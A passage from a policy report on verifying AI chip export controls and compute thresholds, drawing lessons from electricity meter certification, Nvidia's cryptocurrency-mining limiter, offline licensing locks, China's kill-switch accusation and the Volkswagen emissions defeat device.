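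Once inside, inspectors would have an advantage over police at the roadside, because thousands of chips may be in one building. They could pick 300 chips at random from the register and have each one sign a new number, which would probably reveal the problem if 1% of the chips were missing. To catch an ordinary computer answering with a copied key, inspectors would also have to open some servers, or set the chip a calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time.

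The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. Suppose there are 500 foreign sites, and each visit takes three people a week, including travel and paperwork. Visiting every site once a year would take 1,500 person-weeks, or about 38 inspectors working 40 weeks each. The EU uses about 60,000 officers to check drivers' hours, though many of them have other duties. The ten extra BIS employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act could visit only about 130 of the 500 sites a year, even if they did nothing else.

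Regulators would also need a penalty they could collect. German police can keep a lorry off the road until the company pays, but a shell company that has sent its chips to China may have nothing left to seize. The seller could instead take a deposit on each chip and return the money in instalments while the chip keeps passing its location checks. If a smuggler could resell a chip in China for $10,000 more than it cost, the deposit would have to exceed $10,000 to remove the profit. Honest buyers would have a lot of money tied up and would need a way to recover it when a chip broke, such as returning the chip to the seller.

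## Electricity meters and the metering of computation

State authorities approve tachographs, but notified bodies certify the electricity meters that suppliers use to calculate people's bills. These meters are much like a usage meter in an AI chip, because both count a quantity for years in a customer's building and other people have to rely on the total. Yet in tests that became widely known in 2017, some certified meters recorded nearly seven times the electricity that had passed through them.

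### How accurate an electricity meter must be

The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Measuring Instruments Directive, sets the rules for electricity meters in homes, businesses and light industry. It has three accuracy classes, of which C is the strictest. Each class has a maximum permissible error, the largest difference allowed between the meter's reading and the true value. Meters must also withstand disturbances such as harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's 50 Hz frequency.

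| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum error with a normal current, at 5 to 30 °C | 3.5% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Maximum error with a normal current, in the most extreme temperatures | 9% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Maximum effect of direct current and harmonics | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |

A class A meter in a mild climate may therefore show 1,035 kWh after a household has used 1,000. But the manufacturer may not make every meter read 3% high, because the directive forbids meters that systematically favour one party.

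A laboratory changes one condition at a time, such as temperature or voltage, and keeps the others constant. It then combines the separate errors a, b and c:

total error = √(a² + b² + c²).

Errors of 1%, 1% and 0.5% give a total of 1.5%. This total is reasonable if the conditions affect the meter independently, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two conditions occur together.

The manufacturer can choose a type examination followed by module D or module F, or choose module H1. Every route includes an outside examination of the design and some outside check on production.

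### Sealing the part of the software that measures

The European Union also requires manufacturers to secure the software that determines the reading and keep other programs from interfering with it. Tampering must leave evidence, and it must be impossible to reset the total while the meter is in use. Inspectors must be able to test the meter after installation, using a procedure described in its manual.

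Notified bodies can follow a software guide from WELMEC (2023), an association of Europe's measurement authorities. The guide separates a meter's "legally relevant" software from its other software. The two communicate through a small interface, and the manufacturer documents every command and piece of data that can cross it. Once a notified body has certified the separation, the manufacturer can update the other software freely.

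The legally relevant part of the software can change too, if national law allows. The meter must check that an update comes from the manufacturer and suits that type of meter, and must record every attempt to install one. In a design that WELMEC accepts, the meter blocks further updates when this record is full, and only an inspection authority can reseal the meter after someone has erased the record.

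The same separation would let a chip company release a faster maths library without returning to the assessor, as long as the library couldn't affect the counter. But the assessor would need to examine the counter more closely than an electricity meter. WELMEC puts electricity meters in risk class C, for which assessors rely on documents and functional tests. They examine source code only in the stricter class E, which would be a better starting point for a meter whose owner might hire experts to defeat it.

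A chip also has no display, whereas every electricity meter must currently have one that the customer can read. From October 2028, *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) will allow a remote display instead, if the result is traceable to the meter and tampering leaves evidence. A signed report from a chip could meet a similar rule.

### Checks on meters in use

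National law governs most checks after installation. In the Netherlands, a state agency supervises the accuracy of meters, and the network operators commission statistical checks. Inspectors test a sample of similar meters and use the results to judge the whole group, so they don't have to visit every home. The testing company Kiwa did these checks in 2017 and 2020 (Kiwa, *Statistische controle kWh-meters*, 2018; Blankvoort, *Statistische controle kWh-meters*, 2021).

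Dutch customers who distrust their meter can have it tested, but they pay if it passes. According to the University of Twente, this test was unsuitable for finding the errors its researchers had found. The inspectors, like laboratories, used a perfectly smooth voltage and a simple load, and the meters worked correctly under those conditions.

### What the Twente researchers found

Some customers had complained of higher bills after an electronic meter replaced their old spinning-disc meter. Frank Leferink of the University of Twente and two colleagues in Amsterdam therefore connected nine electronic meters in series with a disc meter, so that the same current flowed through all of them. Each test lasted at least a week. They published the results in IEEE Electromagnetic Compatibility Magazine (2016).

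| Load | Errors of the nine meters |
|---|---|
| 1,800-watt heater | Under 3% |
| 20 LED lamps and 30 energy-saving lamps | Under 3% |
| The same lamps on a dimmer at a medium setting (90°) | −28% to +64% |
| The same lamps and dimmer setting, with a coil that slows changes in current | Under 3% |
| The same lamps on a dimmer at a low setting (135°) | −32% to +582% |

At the low setting, the dimmer blocks the first three-quarters of each half-wave of the voltage and then switches on abruptly. Five of the nine meters read far too high and two read about 30% too low. The meters that read high used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that responds to how fast the current changes. Those that read low had a sensor that measures the current's magnetic field instead.

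The test with the added coil is good evidence that abrupt changes in current caused the errors, because the lamps and the dimmer setting stayed the same. The errors also depended on the meter. In earlier tests of several single-phase meters, the researchers found no errors larger than the specification allowed, even when they injected interference.

All the meters met the legal requirements, and the Dutch metrology institute VSL confirmed the results. Leferink estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had a type of meter that could give inaccurate readings, whether or not they had received a wrong bill.

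### How often it happened in homes

According to BEAMA's *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017), the industry body ESMIG said that the interference grossly exceeded EU limits for household equipment and would not occur in "any imaginable normal household scenario". The researchers replied to such criticism that an average household has 47 bulbs, close to the 50 they used. But few households would connect all of them to one dimmer and turn it down low.

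The Dutch network operators accepted the laboratory results but called the test conditions extreme. During 2016 they investigated a few dozen complaints about unexplained consumption, in a country with more than eight million households. They attributed the consumption to causes such as new babies, pond pumps and a broken sauna, and found no faulty meter, though one case was still open when Netbeheer Nederland published *Slimme energiemeters in huis correct en nauwkeurig* (2023). A minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that no meter in field checks had exceeded the permitted error.

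These checks suggest that huge overcharges were rare. They are weaker evidence about smaller errors and reveal little about meters that read too low, because customers have no reason to complain about a surprisingly small bill.

Later work also undermined ESMIG's claim about normal households. Azpúrua, Pous and colleagues tested 16 meters from across Europe with signals recorded from household appliances and at real supply points. Signals recorded on site also caused errors of several hundred percent. Hartman and van den Brom's *From Susceptible Static Energy Meters to Electromagnetic Compatible Energy Measurements* (2023) reports that researchers had by then tested more than 70 meters and found cases of metering errors in real buildings with ordinary commercial equipment.

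### New tests for meters

EURAMET's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* describes a European research project set up to improve the tests, because all the faulty meters had passed inspection under the directive. The project, MeterEMI (2020), aimed to determine the extent of the problem by measuring interference at a representative selection of metered sites. The testing company NMi built equipment to reproduce the rapid changes and high peaks in current that had caused trouble.

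Dutch rules now require new meters to work correctly with all the test signals, but the European standard took longer. Hartman and van den Brom reported in 2023 that a task force was still choosing signals for an addition to it, about seven years after the first results. The choice is difficult partly because a small change in the test can greatly change a meter's reading. *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors to changes in non-sinusoidal load* reports that, as a dimmer and its electrical connection were gradually adjusted, readings ranged from five times the true consumption to almost nothing.

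The notified bodies had followed the standards, but the standards left out loads that made some meters fail. A usage meter in an AI chip could fail in the same way if a laboratory tested it only on typical training jobs.

### Three ways to count a chip's operations

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. Two are the guarantee processor and the small security blocks described earlier, and the third adapts a chip's existing performance counters.

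| Design | How it counts | Cost or development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted performance counters | The chip reports totals from counters it already has | Cheapest, because most of the hardware exists | Firmware can access the counters |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | A separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip | One version might take under two years to design and test | A single successful attack defeats it |
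| Small security blocks | Thousands of blocks across the chip each track an allowance that shrinks with use | Under 1% of an H100's area for 10,000 blocks | The blocks have no protective enclosure |

The H100's existing counters track arithmetic, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips, and power. An assessor could compare them and ask for an explanation when a chip uses full power but records little arithmetic. But an owner who could change one counter through the firmware might be able to change the others too. Ansari therefore suggests adapted counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors where regulators need more assurance.

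A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) has an enclosure that can destroy the AI chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think companies could add one version to existing chips, which would avoid waiting years for new chips to replace old ones. An assessor would have to test whether the FlexHEG processor can use what crosses the enclosure to work out how much arithmetic the AI chip does, because a short instruction can start a very long calculation.

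None of these is close to certification. Ansari cites other researchers who found no working prototypes, and the development time of 18 months to four years doesn't include writing a standard or training assessors.

### Defining one operation

The Measuring Instruments Directive applies only to the instruments it lists, but legislators can extend the list. The 2026 amendment added meters in charging stations for electric vehicles, with their own accuracy classes and a smallest quantity that they must measure accurately. It also lets notified bodies prepare and issue certificates under some of the new rules before those rules apply. A similar annex for computation would first have to define the unit of computation.

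Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The total is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

just above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Other ways of counting the same run give different answers.

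| Counting rule | Total | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Every multiplication and addition counts as one | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one together | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| An 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, and 80% of operations use 8 bits | 0.72 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Multiplications by zero that the chip skips don't count, and it skips a quarter of all operations | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
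| The first two operations in each six count again because the chip repeats them to save memory | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The number of bits determines how precisely the chip stores each number. Lower precision saves time and memory, and developers use it where it does little harm to the model. US export rules already weight a chip's speed by precision, so a regulator might want to weight the computation used in training the same way. But then a company could drop below the threshold by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, even if the resulting model was just as capable.

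Skipping multiplications by zero is called sparsity. Chip makers often advertise a "sparse" speed that counts the skipped multiplications and is twice the "dense" speed. A developer who estimated total operations from the sparse speed could therefore report twice as many as one who used the dense speed for the same chips.

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. This suggests that precision makes no difference, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. But the definition excludes arithmetic on integers, which some chips can use for AI. And "assignment" could include storing a number, so a literal count would depend on how the program used memory. These ambiguities may not matter much for a developer's rough estimate, but two certified meters could both follow the Act and give different counts for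 the same computation.

Electrical engineers have had a similar problem with reactive power, the part of electrical power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Different definitions of it agree when the current is undistorted, but the IEEE Electromagnetic Compatibility Magazine article cites measurements on distorted currents that differed by up to 52%.

### A reference workload

A laboratory can calculate in advance how many operations the meter should record. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, so with 8,192 rows the meter should record about 1.1 trillion. The laboratory could repeat the test at different precisions, with and without sparsity, and compare each reading with the calculated count.

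It would also need less convenient jobs, such as many tiny matrices, or arithmetic on parts of the chip that normally do other work. A digital counter doesn't drift with temperature like an analogue sensor, so its largest errors would probably come from operations its designers didn't connect to it. Some test jobs should be secret and written by people trying to make the meter read low. The assessor would have to add new jobs as training methods changed, or the standard could fall behind, as the one for electricity meters did.

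Software complicates the test because a library may add zeros to a matrix to fit it to the chip's circuits, so the same program could perform more operations after a library update. The standard would need to specify whether a meter should count only the operations the program requires or all the operations the chip performs. Counting all of them is easier to test, but an inefficient company would then reach the threshold sooner than an efficient one training the same model.

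### The permitted error for a fleet of chips

A percentage error that is acceptable in a household electricity meter can be much too large in the meters on a data centre's chips. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that each average 400 trillion operations per second. Together they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If every chip's meter reads 4% low, the unrecorded operations are enough for a training run at the threshold. With 200,000 chips, a shortfall of 0.4% would be enough, which is less than the 0.7% error allowed for a class C electricity meter.

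Random errors matter less. If each of the 20,000 meters has an independent error of typically 2%, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by only about 0.014%. A standard could therefore tolerate fairly large errors in single chips but should set a very small limit on any error that all chips of a model share. For the same reason, legislators forbade electricity meters from favouring one party.

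The rule for adding up the chips' counts would also have to prevent double counting and omissions. Each chip could count only its own arithmetic and sign the total with its own key, and the regulator would compare the reports with a register of the company's chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between chips could help verify which ones worked together.

Even a complete total from the meter would cover the whole data centre, while the threshold applies to one model, so a verifier would have to check how the company divides the total. The company might fine-tune that model months later on other chips, or run customers' requests on the same chips between training jobs. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a company declares what its chips did and a verifier repeats some of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust, to show that too few unexplained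 chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Electricity bills provide an independent check on the amount of computation a company reports. If each chip averages 400 trillion operations per second, the example run takes 8.3 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kW, the run uses about 12 million kWh. But if the chips averaged anywhere from 300 to 500 trillion operations per second, the same electricity could have powered 0.9 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill therefore couldn't establish which side of the threshold the run was on, but it would reveal if a company had reported a tenth of the true total.

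Regulators would need such checks because the company that owned the chips would benefit from low readings, and there would be no overcharged customers to complain. An inspector could also choose chips at random and have them run a new reference workload. This would take minutes, and the chips could stay in their racks.

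## Licensing locks and the graphics cards limited for cryptocurrency mining

A usage meter reports how much computation a chip has done, while a licensing lock can stop the chip when it reaches the amount its owner is allowed. Locks for AI chips are still proposals, but Nvidia has sold graphics cards that slowed down when used to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia described the limit as secure, then accidentally removed most of it from one model within three weeks.

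### How an offline licence works

In 2024 researchers at RAND proposed offline licensing, in which a chip checks a digital licence itself and doesn't need a live connection to the issuer. According to O'Gara and colleagues, such a lock could work like this:

1. The issuer writes a licence that names one chip, a permitted amount of use and a serial number, and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the maker has stored in memory that the owner can't change.
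3. The chip confirms that the licence names it, and that the serial number is higher than on the last licence it accepted.
4. As the chip works, a meter counts down the permitted amount.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence.

In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari.

The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they are easier to count than arithmetic operations. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles per second, a licence for 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles would last for 30 days of continuous use. An expiry date would be simpler for the owner, but the chip would need a clock that nobody could set back. A cycle counter doesn't need such a clock, but it stops while the chip is off, so a smuggler could ship a chip to China with most of its allowance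 unused.

CNAS (2024) suggested using renewable licences against owners who acquired chips in violation of export agreements or refused a legally required check. An issuer could also require a successful location check for each renewal, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its last allowance ran out.

A laboratory could test much of this directly. It would give the chip a forged licence, a used one and one issued for a different chip, and check whether the chip rejected all three. It would also try to restore the counter to an earlier value, for instance by cutting the power while the chip is updating it.

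### Firmware locks, linked chips and embedded off-switches

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version of offline licensing that companies could add through a firmware update. Existing AI chips might support it within a year if they can verify firmware, block older versions and store data securely while switched off. An owner with physical access could attack it more easily than a lock built into the circuits, but might need expensive equipment and struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips.

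Another RAND proposal, Fixed Set, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with an authorised group of other chips. A smuggler could still use small groups, but would struggle to link thousands of chips for a large training run. The US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on limiting connections outside the group to less than 1 GB per second. Ansari rates such chip-level limits as speculative, partly because training methods that need less communication are improving. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

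Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the lock from the thousands of small security blocks that could also serve as a usage meter. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. It generates a random number, accepts only a licence that the issuer has signed for that number, and disables the operation when its allowance reaches zero. The main design stores only the issuer's public key in the chip, so an owner who cut it open would find no secret to copy.

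Petrie's blocks stop unless they receive permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown, shielded building. This makes the lock harder to avoid but easier to trigger by accident. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a licence that lasts for days protects against a network fault only while the electricity stays on. After a power cut, a data centre with 20,000 chips and 10,000 blocks in each would need 200 million new licences to restart fully. If the network had failed too, the operator would have to use one of Petrie's emergency routes, such as a satellite link or storage devices carried to the site.

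### The mining limit on Nvidia's graphics cards

The technical blog struct (2024) compares hardware controls on AI chips to digital rights management, the technology film and game companies use to restrict copying. In both cases, the owner may want to defeat the lock, as cryptocurrency miners did in 2021. The miners earned money by repeating a particular calculation on graphics cards, and they bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

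On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect mining of Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, but it also had commercial reasons. It was launching separate, higher-priced processors for miners, and it could avoid competing with large numbers of used gaming cards if mining collapsed.

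Buyers had to rely on Nvidia's assurance that the limit would hold. A spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the card's driver (the software that operates it), chip and firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. In March, Nvidia released a driver for developers and testers that left out part of the limiting code. The cards accepted it because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already online and had no expiry date. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the release only partly undid the limit, because some of the other checks still worked and the driver didn't run on Linux, which large miners preferred.

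Nvidia tried again in May with revised cards whose firmware did not work with older drivers, and it extended the limit to three more models (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). In August the mining-software company NiceHash restored about 70% of the cards' mining performance. On 7 May 2022 it announced that it could restore full mining performance on some cards (The Block, 2022, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that an independent test confirmed this and that only two models could not yet be fully unlocked.

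Ethereum stopped relying on miners on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limit from its drivers about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that one card then mined a similar currency more than a third faster.

### What an independent assessor could have caught

| What went wrong | What an assessor could have done before sale | What someone had to do after sale |
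|---|---|---|
| Nvidia released a driver without the full limit | Audit how the company kept internal software from reaching the public | Test every new driver with mining software before its release |
| Cards went on accepting that driver | Point out that Nvidia had no way to cancel a driver it had signed | Block the faulty driver on cards already in use |
| Some miners used the cards' full capacity by mining a second currency at the same time | Test the limit on mixed jobs written by people trying to avoid it | Repeat the tests as mining software changed |
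| NiceHash removed the limit on most models | Attack the limit and estimate how long it would last | Watch for new methods and make Nvidia respond |

The faulty driver came out after any certificate would have been issued, but an assessor could have seen the danger before the launch, because the limit depended on every driver Nvidia signed and one bad release could undo it. The revised cards refused older drivers, but that doesn't stop Nvidia from signing a faulty new one. Running ordinary mining software as a routine test of the faulty driver would probably have caught the mistake in minutes.

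An assessor would have had more trouble anticipating NiceHash's bypass. Outsiders took about three months to get around part of the revised limit and almost a year to remove it completely. A laboratory with access to the source code might have been faster, but it would usually have only weeks to attempt the attack. Even after a careful assessment, a certificate could have been accurate in May 2021 and wrong a year later. Nobody could then have forced Nvidia to repair the limit, because no law required it.

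The limit may still have been useful to Nvidia. Ethereum mining ended less than 16 months after the revised cards appeared, and miners could use fully unlocked cards for only about the last four of those months. An AI chip's lock might have to last five years. NiceHash also announced that it had defeated the limit because it wanted miners to use its software, while a smuggler who defeated a lock would keep it secret.

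A licensing lock that counts all of a chip's work would avoid one of the mining limit's weaknesses, because it doesn't need to identify what the chip is being used for. Nvidia's drivers had to distinguish mining from games, so mining a mix of two currencies could cause them to misclassify the work.

### Processor features that customers pay to activate

Intel has sold server processors with locks that customers had less reason to attack. Under a program called Intel On Demand, customers could pay once or by usage to activate extra features built into the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system in commercial use.

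Intel's customers could ignore the lock if they didn't need the locked features, because the rest of the processor worked normally. Those who did need them could buy a licence, so it made no sense to spend more than the licence price on an attack. They also risked losing contracts and support if Intel caught them cheating. A smuggler can't buy a licence for an AI chip, so defeating the lock could be worth almost as much as the chip.

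But even these customers disliked the idea of paying to use circuits they already owned. In November 2025 Intel archived the software behind On Demand, and has removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel appears to have abandoned the program, so it is better evidence that a chip company can build a lock than that buyers will accept one.

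### China's summons and Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

A foreign buyer's main fear is that someone else could turn its chips off. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", Fortune (2025) reported. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. It also wanted supporting documents. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to TRT World (2025).

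CTV News noted that the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo was "skeptical" of the accusation because the announcement contained so little detail.

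The accusation is weak evidence that the H20 had a hidden lock, but better evidence that proposing a lock can make buyers suspicious of chips that don't have one. The Chinese regulator pointed out that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a company has already added a feature without announcing it.

Nvidia denied the accusation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex covered on 6 August in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip,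 a 1993 US government project that combined strong encryption with a way for the government to read the messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users trusted it less because the government had access.

Supporters of licensing locks accept part of this argument. Petrie considers an attacker who steals the issuer's keys, or who permanently disables the chips by destroying every copy of the keys. His precautions include backups in several places and separate keys for different batches of chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that regulators with too much power to restrict chips could misuse it.

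Reber's argument is strongest against secret controls. An announced licensing lock wouldn't be a secret backdoor, and the Chip Security Act leaves out kill switches. Owners knew about Nvidia's own mining limit but couldn't turn it off. But a thief with the issuer's keys could abuse an announced lock just as easily as a secret one, and an AI chip that stops could do more harm than a graphics card that mines slowly.

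Reber also distinguishes kill switches from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia is making its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. The tool isn't a kill switch, but a buyer might reasonably ask which other optional features could become compulsory.

### Whether a certificate could rule out a hidden lock

Reber's post calls for "independent validation" of product security. A laboratory could check whether a declared lock works, because it would know what should stop the chip and could test whether it does. To prove that no hidden lock exists, though, it would have to rule out every possible trigger. Suppose a chip stops when it receives a secret 128-bit number. A laboratory that tried a billion numbers per second for ten years would cover only about one in 10²¹ of the possibilities.

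The laboratory would do better to read the source code and circuit design. Opening a sample of chips, as Petrie recommends, could reveal changes made during manufacturing. But if the designer had included a hidden lock from the start, the chip would match the design. Evaluators who had Infineon's source code overlooked the EUCLEAK flaw for 14 years, although there is no sign that anyone was hiding it. A designer could disguise a lock as an ordinary mistake, and an evaluator who found it might not be able to tell the difference.

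A buyer could also test for a lock that depends on regular messages from outside, for example by running 100 chips offline for six months. If they all kept working, they probably didn't need monthly permission, but they could still contain a timer that would stop them in their third year. Keeping chips offline permanently would block most remote commands. A government laboratory might accept that, but a cloud company's customers need to connect to its chips.

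The maker could also add a lock through a firmware update after the laboratory had finished. The buyer could refuse all updates, but would then miss security fixes. The chip could instead require both the maker and a laboratory the buyer trusted to sign each update. An exporting government would probably object, since the buyer's laboratory could block an update that repaired the location feature.

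A laboratory could honestly issue a narrower certificate that lists the firmware and design files its evaluators read, how many chips they opened, and how long the chips ran without a connection. This might satisfy a European bank worried about criminals or careless engineering. It would do less to reassure a Chinese ministry that suspected Nvidia and the US government of working together, especially if the laboratory was in a country allied with the United States.

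When a lock is declared, the buyer's remaining doubt is mostly about the licence issuer. A laboratory can confirm that the chip stops only when its licence runs out, but it can't promise that the issuer will renew the licence during a trade dispute. Suppose the United States, Malaysia and a third country each hold a key, and a chip accepts any licence that two of them have signed. The United States couldn't shut down a Malaysian data centre by itself, but it also couldn't stop the other two from licensing chips that it believed smugglers had taken to China. Ansari found proposals for sharing control among several countries, but no detailed design.

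## Diesel cars: approved in the laboratory, caught on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a car was being tested and only then ran the emissions controls fully. In normal driving, the cars produced far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, than the law allowed. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed this software, known as a defeat device, in 11 million cars worldwide. A chipmaker could cheat in a similar way, for instance with firmware that counts operations accurately only in an assessor's laboratory.

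### How a new car got its approval

Cars, like tachographs, need type approval from a national authority. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes how this worked. The carmaker applied to one member state's authority and chose a technical service, a testing organisation working under that authority. The technical service tested the car, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. If the car passed, the authority issued a certificate valid throughout the EU.

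The emissions test put the car on rollers and ran it through a fixed 20-minute, 11 km cycle at set temperatures. Software can easily recognise such a test because the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule.

A European Parliament inquiry found that authorities and technical services did only the checks the law required and earned significant revenue from fees. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, reported that Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities of its own and could review 3.5 test reports an hour. KBA, the German authority, told the inquiry that it did no independent checks after the approval test.

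These were serious weaknesses, but a stricter technical service running the same test would have got the same result. In the United States, carmakers run the approval tests themselves and the authority repeats about 15% of them, yet Volkswagen's cars passed there too. Repeating an auditor's measurements worked in Gujarat because a factory's waste water doesn't change when it is tested again, but Volkswagen's software reduced emissions whenever it detected the test.

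### Three cars on American roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The researchers carried a portable gas analyser in each car and drove on motorways, in cities and in the hills. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the results with the US limit for NOx.

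| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Another maker's car with urea injection | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the hills | No test |

The researchers ruled out some innocent explanations for the high emissions. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the engines were already warm, which normally reduces NOx. But emissions varied with driving conditions. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km, yet stayed below it at a steady 120 km/h on flat roads. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars.

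The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its own tests of cars already in use, but they covered only a few dozen vehicles a year and had found no problem with the Volkswagens. California's regulator followed up the road results and found Volkswagen's explanations unconvincing. It threatened to refuse approval for the company's 2016 models, which helped to get Volkswagen to admit the cheating in August 2015. A chip regulator with power over a company's next design would have similar leverage, especially if the company releases a new one every year.

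### American penalties and European recalls

The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, and announced a week later that it would start screening for defeat devices. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the US total at about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil cases. It also had to repair most of the cars or take them off the market.

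European authorities responded by retesting diesel cars from many makers. Almost all the recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, sometimes by more than ten times, according to the European Court of Auditors. These results alone don't prove the other makers used defeat devices, since a car can pass an easy laboratory test and pollute heavily in harder conditions even if it has no software to detect the test.

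Volkswagen recalled more than eight million cars in the EU. Most recalls were for software updates, and the few public test results suggest the updates achieved little. Automobile clubs tested nine recalled cars and found that NOx emissions fell by an average of 25%. By early 2019 no member state had fined a carmaker under the approval rules, though some had used consumer or commercial law.

Many of the cars are still in use. Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate 10 year anniversary* (2025) estimates that up to 19.1 million vehicles on European roads probably still have defeat devices. This is a campaign group's upper estimate, and it covers far more than the cars Volkswagen admitted to. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that a defeat device is acceptable only to prevent immediate risks of engine damage or an accident (ICCT, *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities*, 2023).

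### What Regulation 2018/858 changed

The EU replaced its approval rules with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. It made four main changes:

- **Audits:** The Commission assesses how national authorities grant approvals and supervise technical services. Authorities from two other member states may also review that supervision, though not if a national accreditation body already monitors the technical services.
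- **Commission powers:** The Commission can test cars, launch recalls, and suspend or withdraw approvals. It can also fine manufacturers and importers up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, but only if no member state has already fined them.
- **Minimum checks:** Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and never fewer than five. At least 20% of the tests must cover exhaust emissions.
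- **Outside testers:** Recognised organisations with an interest in safety or the environment can submit their own results. Road-testing equipment costs about €80,000, but cheaper roadside sensors can pick out the worst cars for further tests.

The minimum number of tests is low. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, would have to test 11 vehicles a year, only three of them for emissions. Testing three cars could still reveal a defeat device, as the American study showed, but only if the authority chose the right models.

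Separate rules introduced a longer laboratory cycle and a test on public roads. Since May 2016, carmakers have also had to declare every strategy their software uses to control emissions, including any that protects the engine by reducing emission controls. An authority that later finds an undeclared strategy doesn't have to prove that the maker intended to cheat, because failing to declare it is itself a breach.

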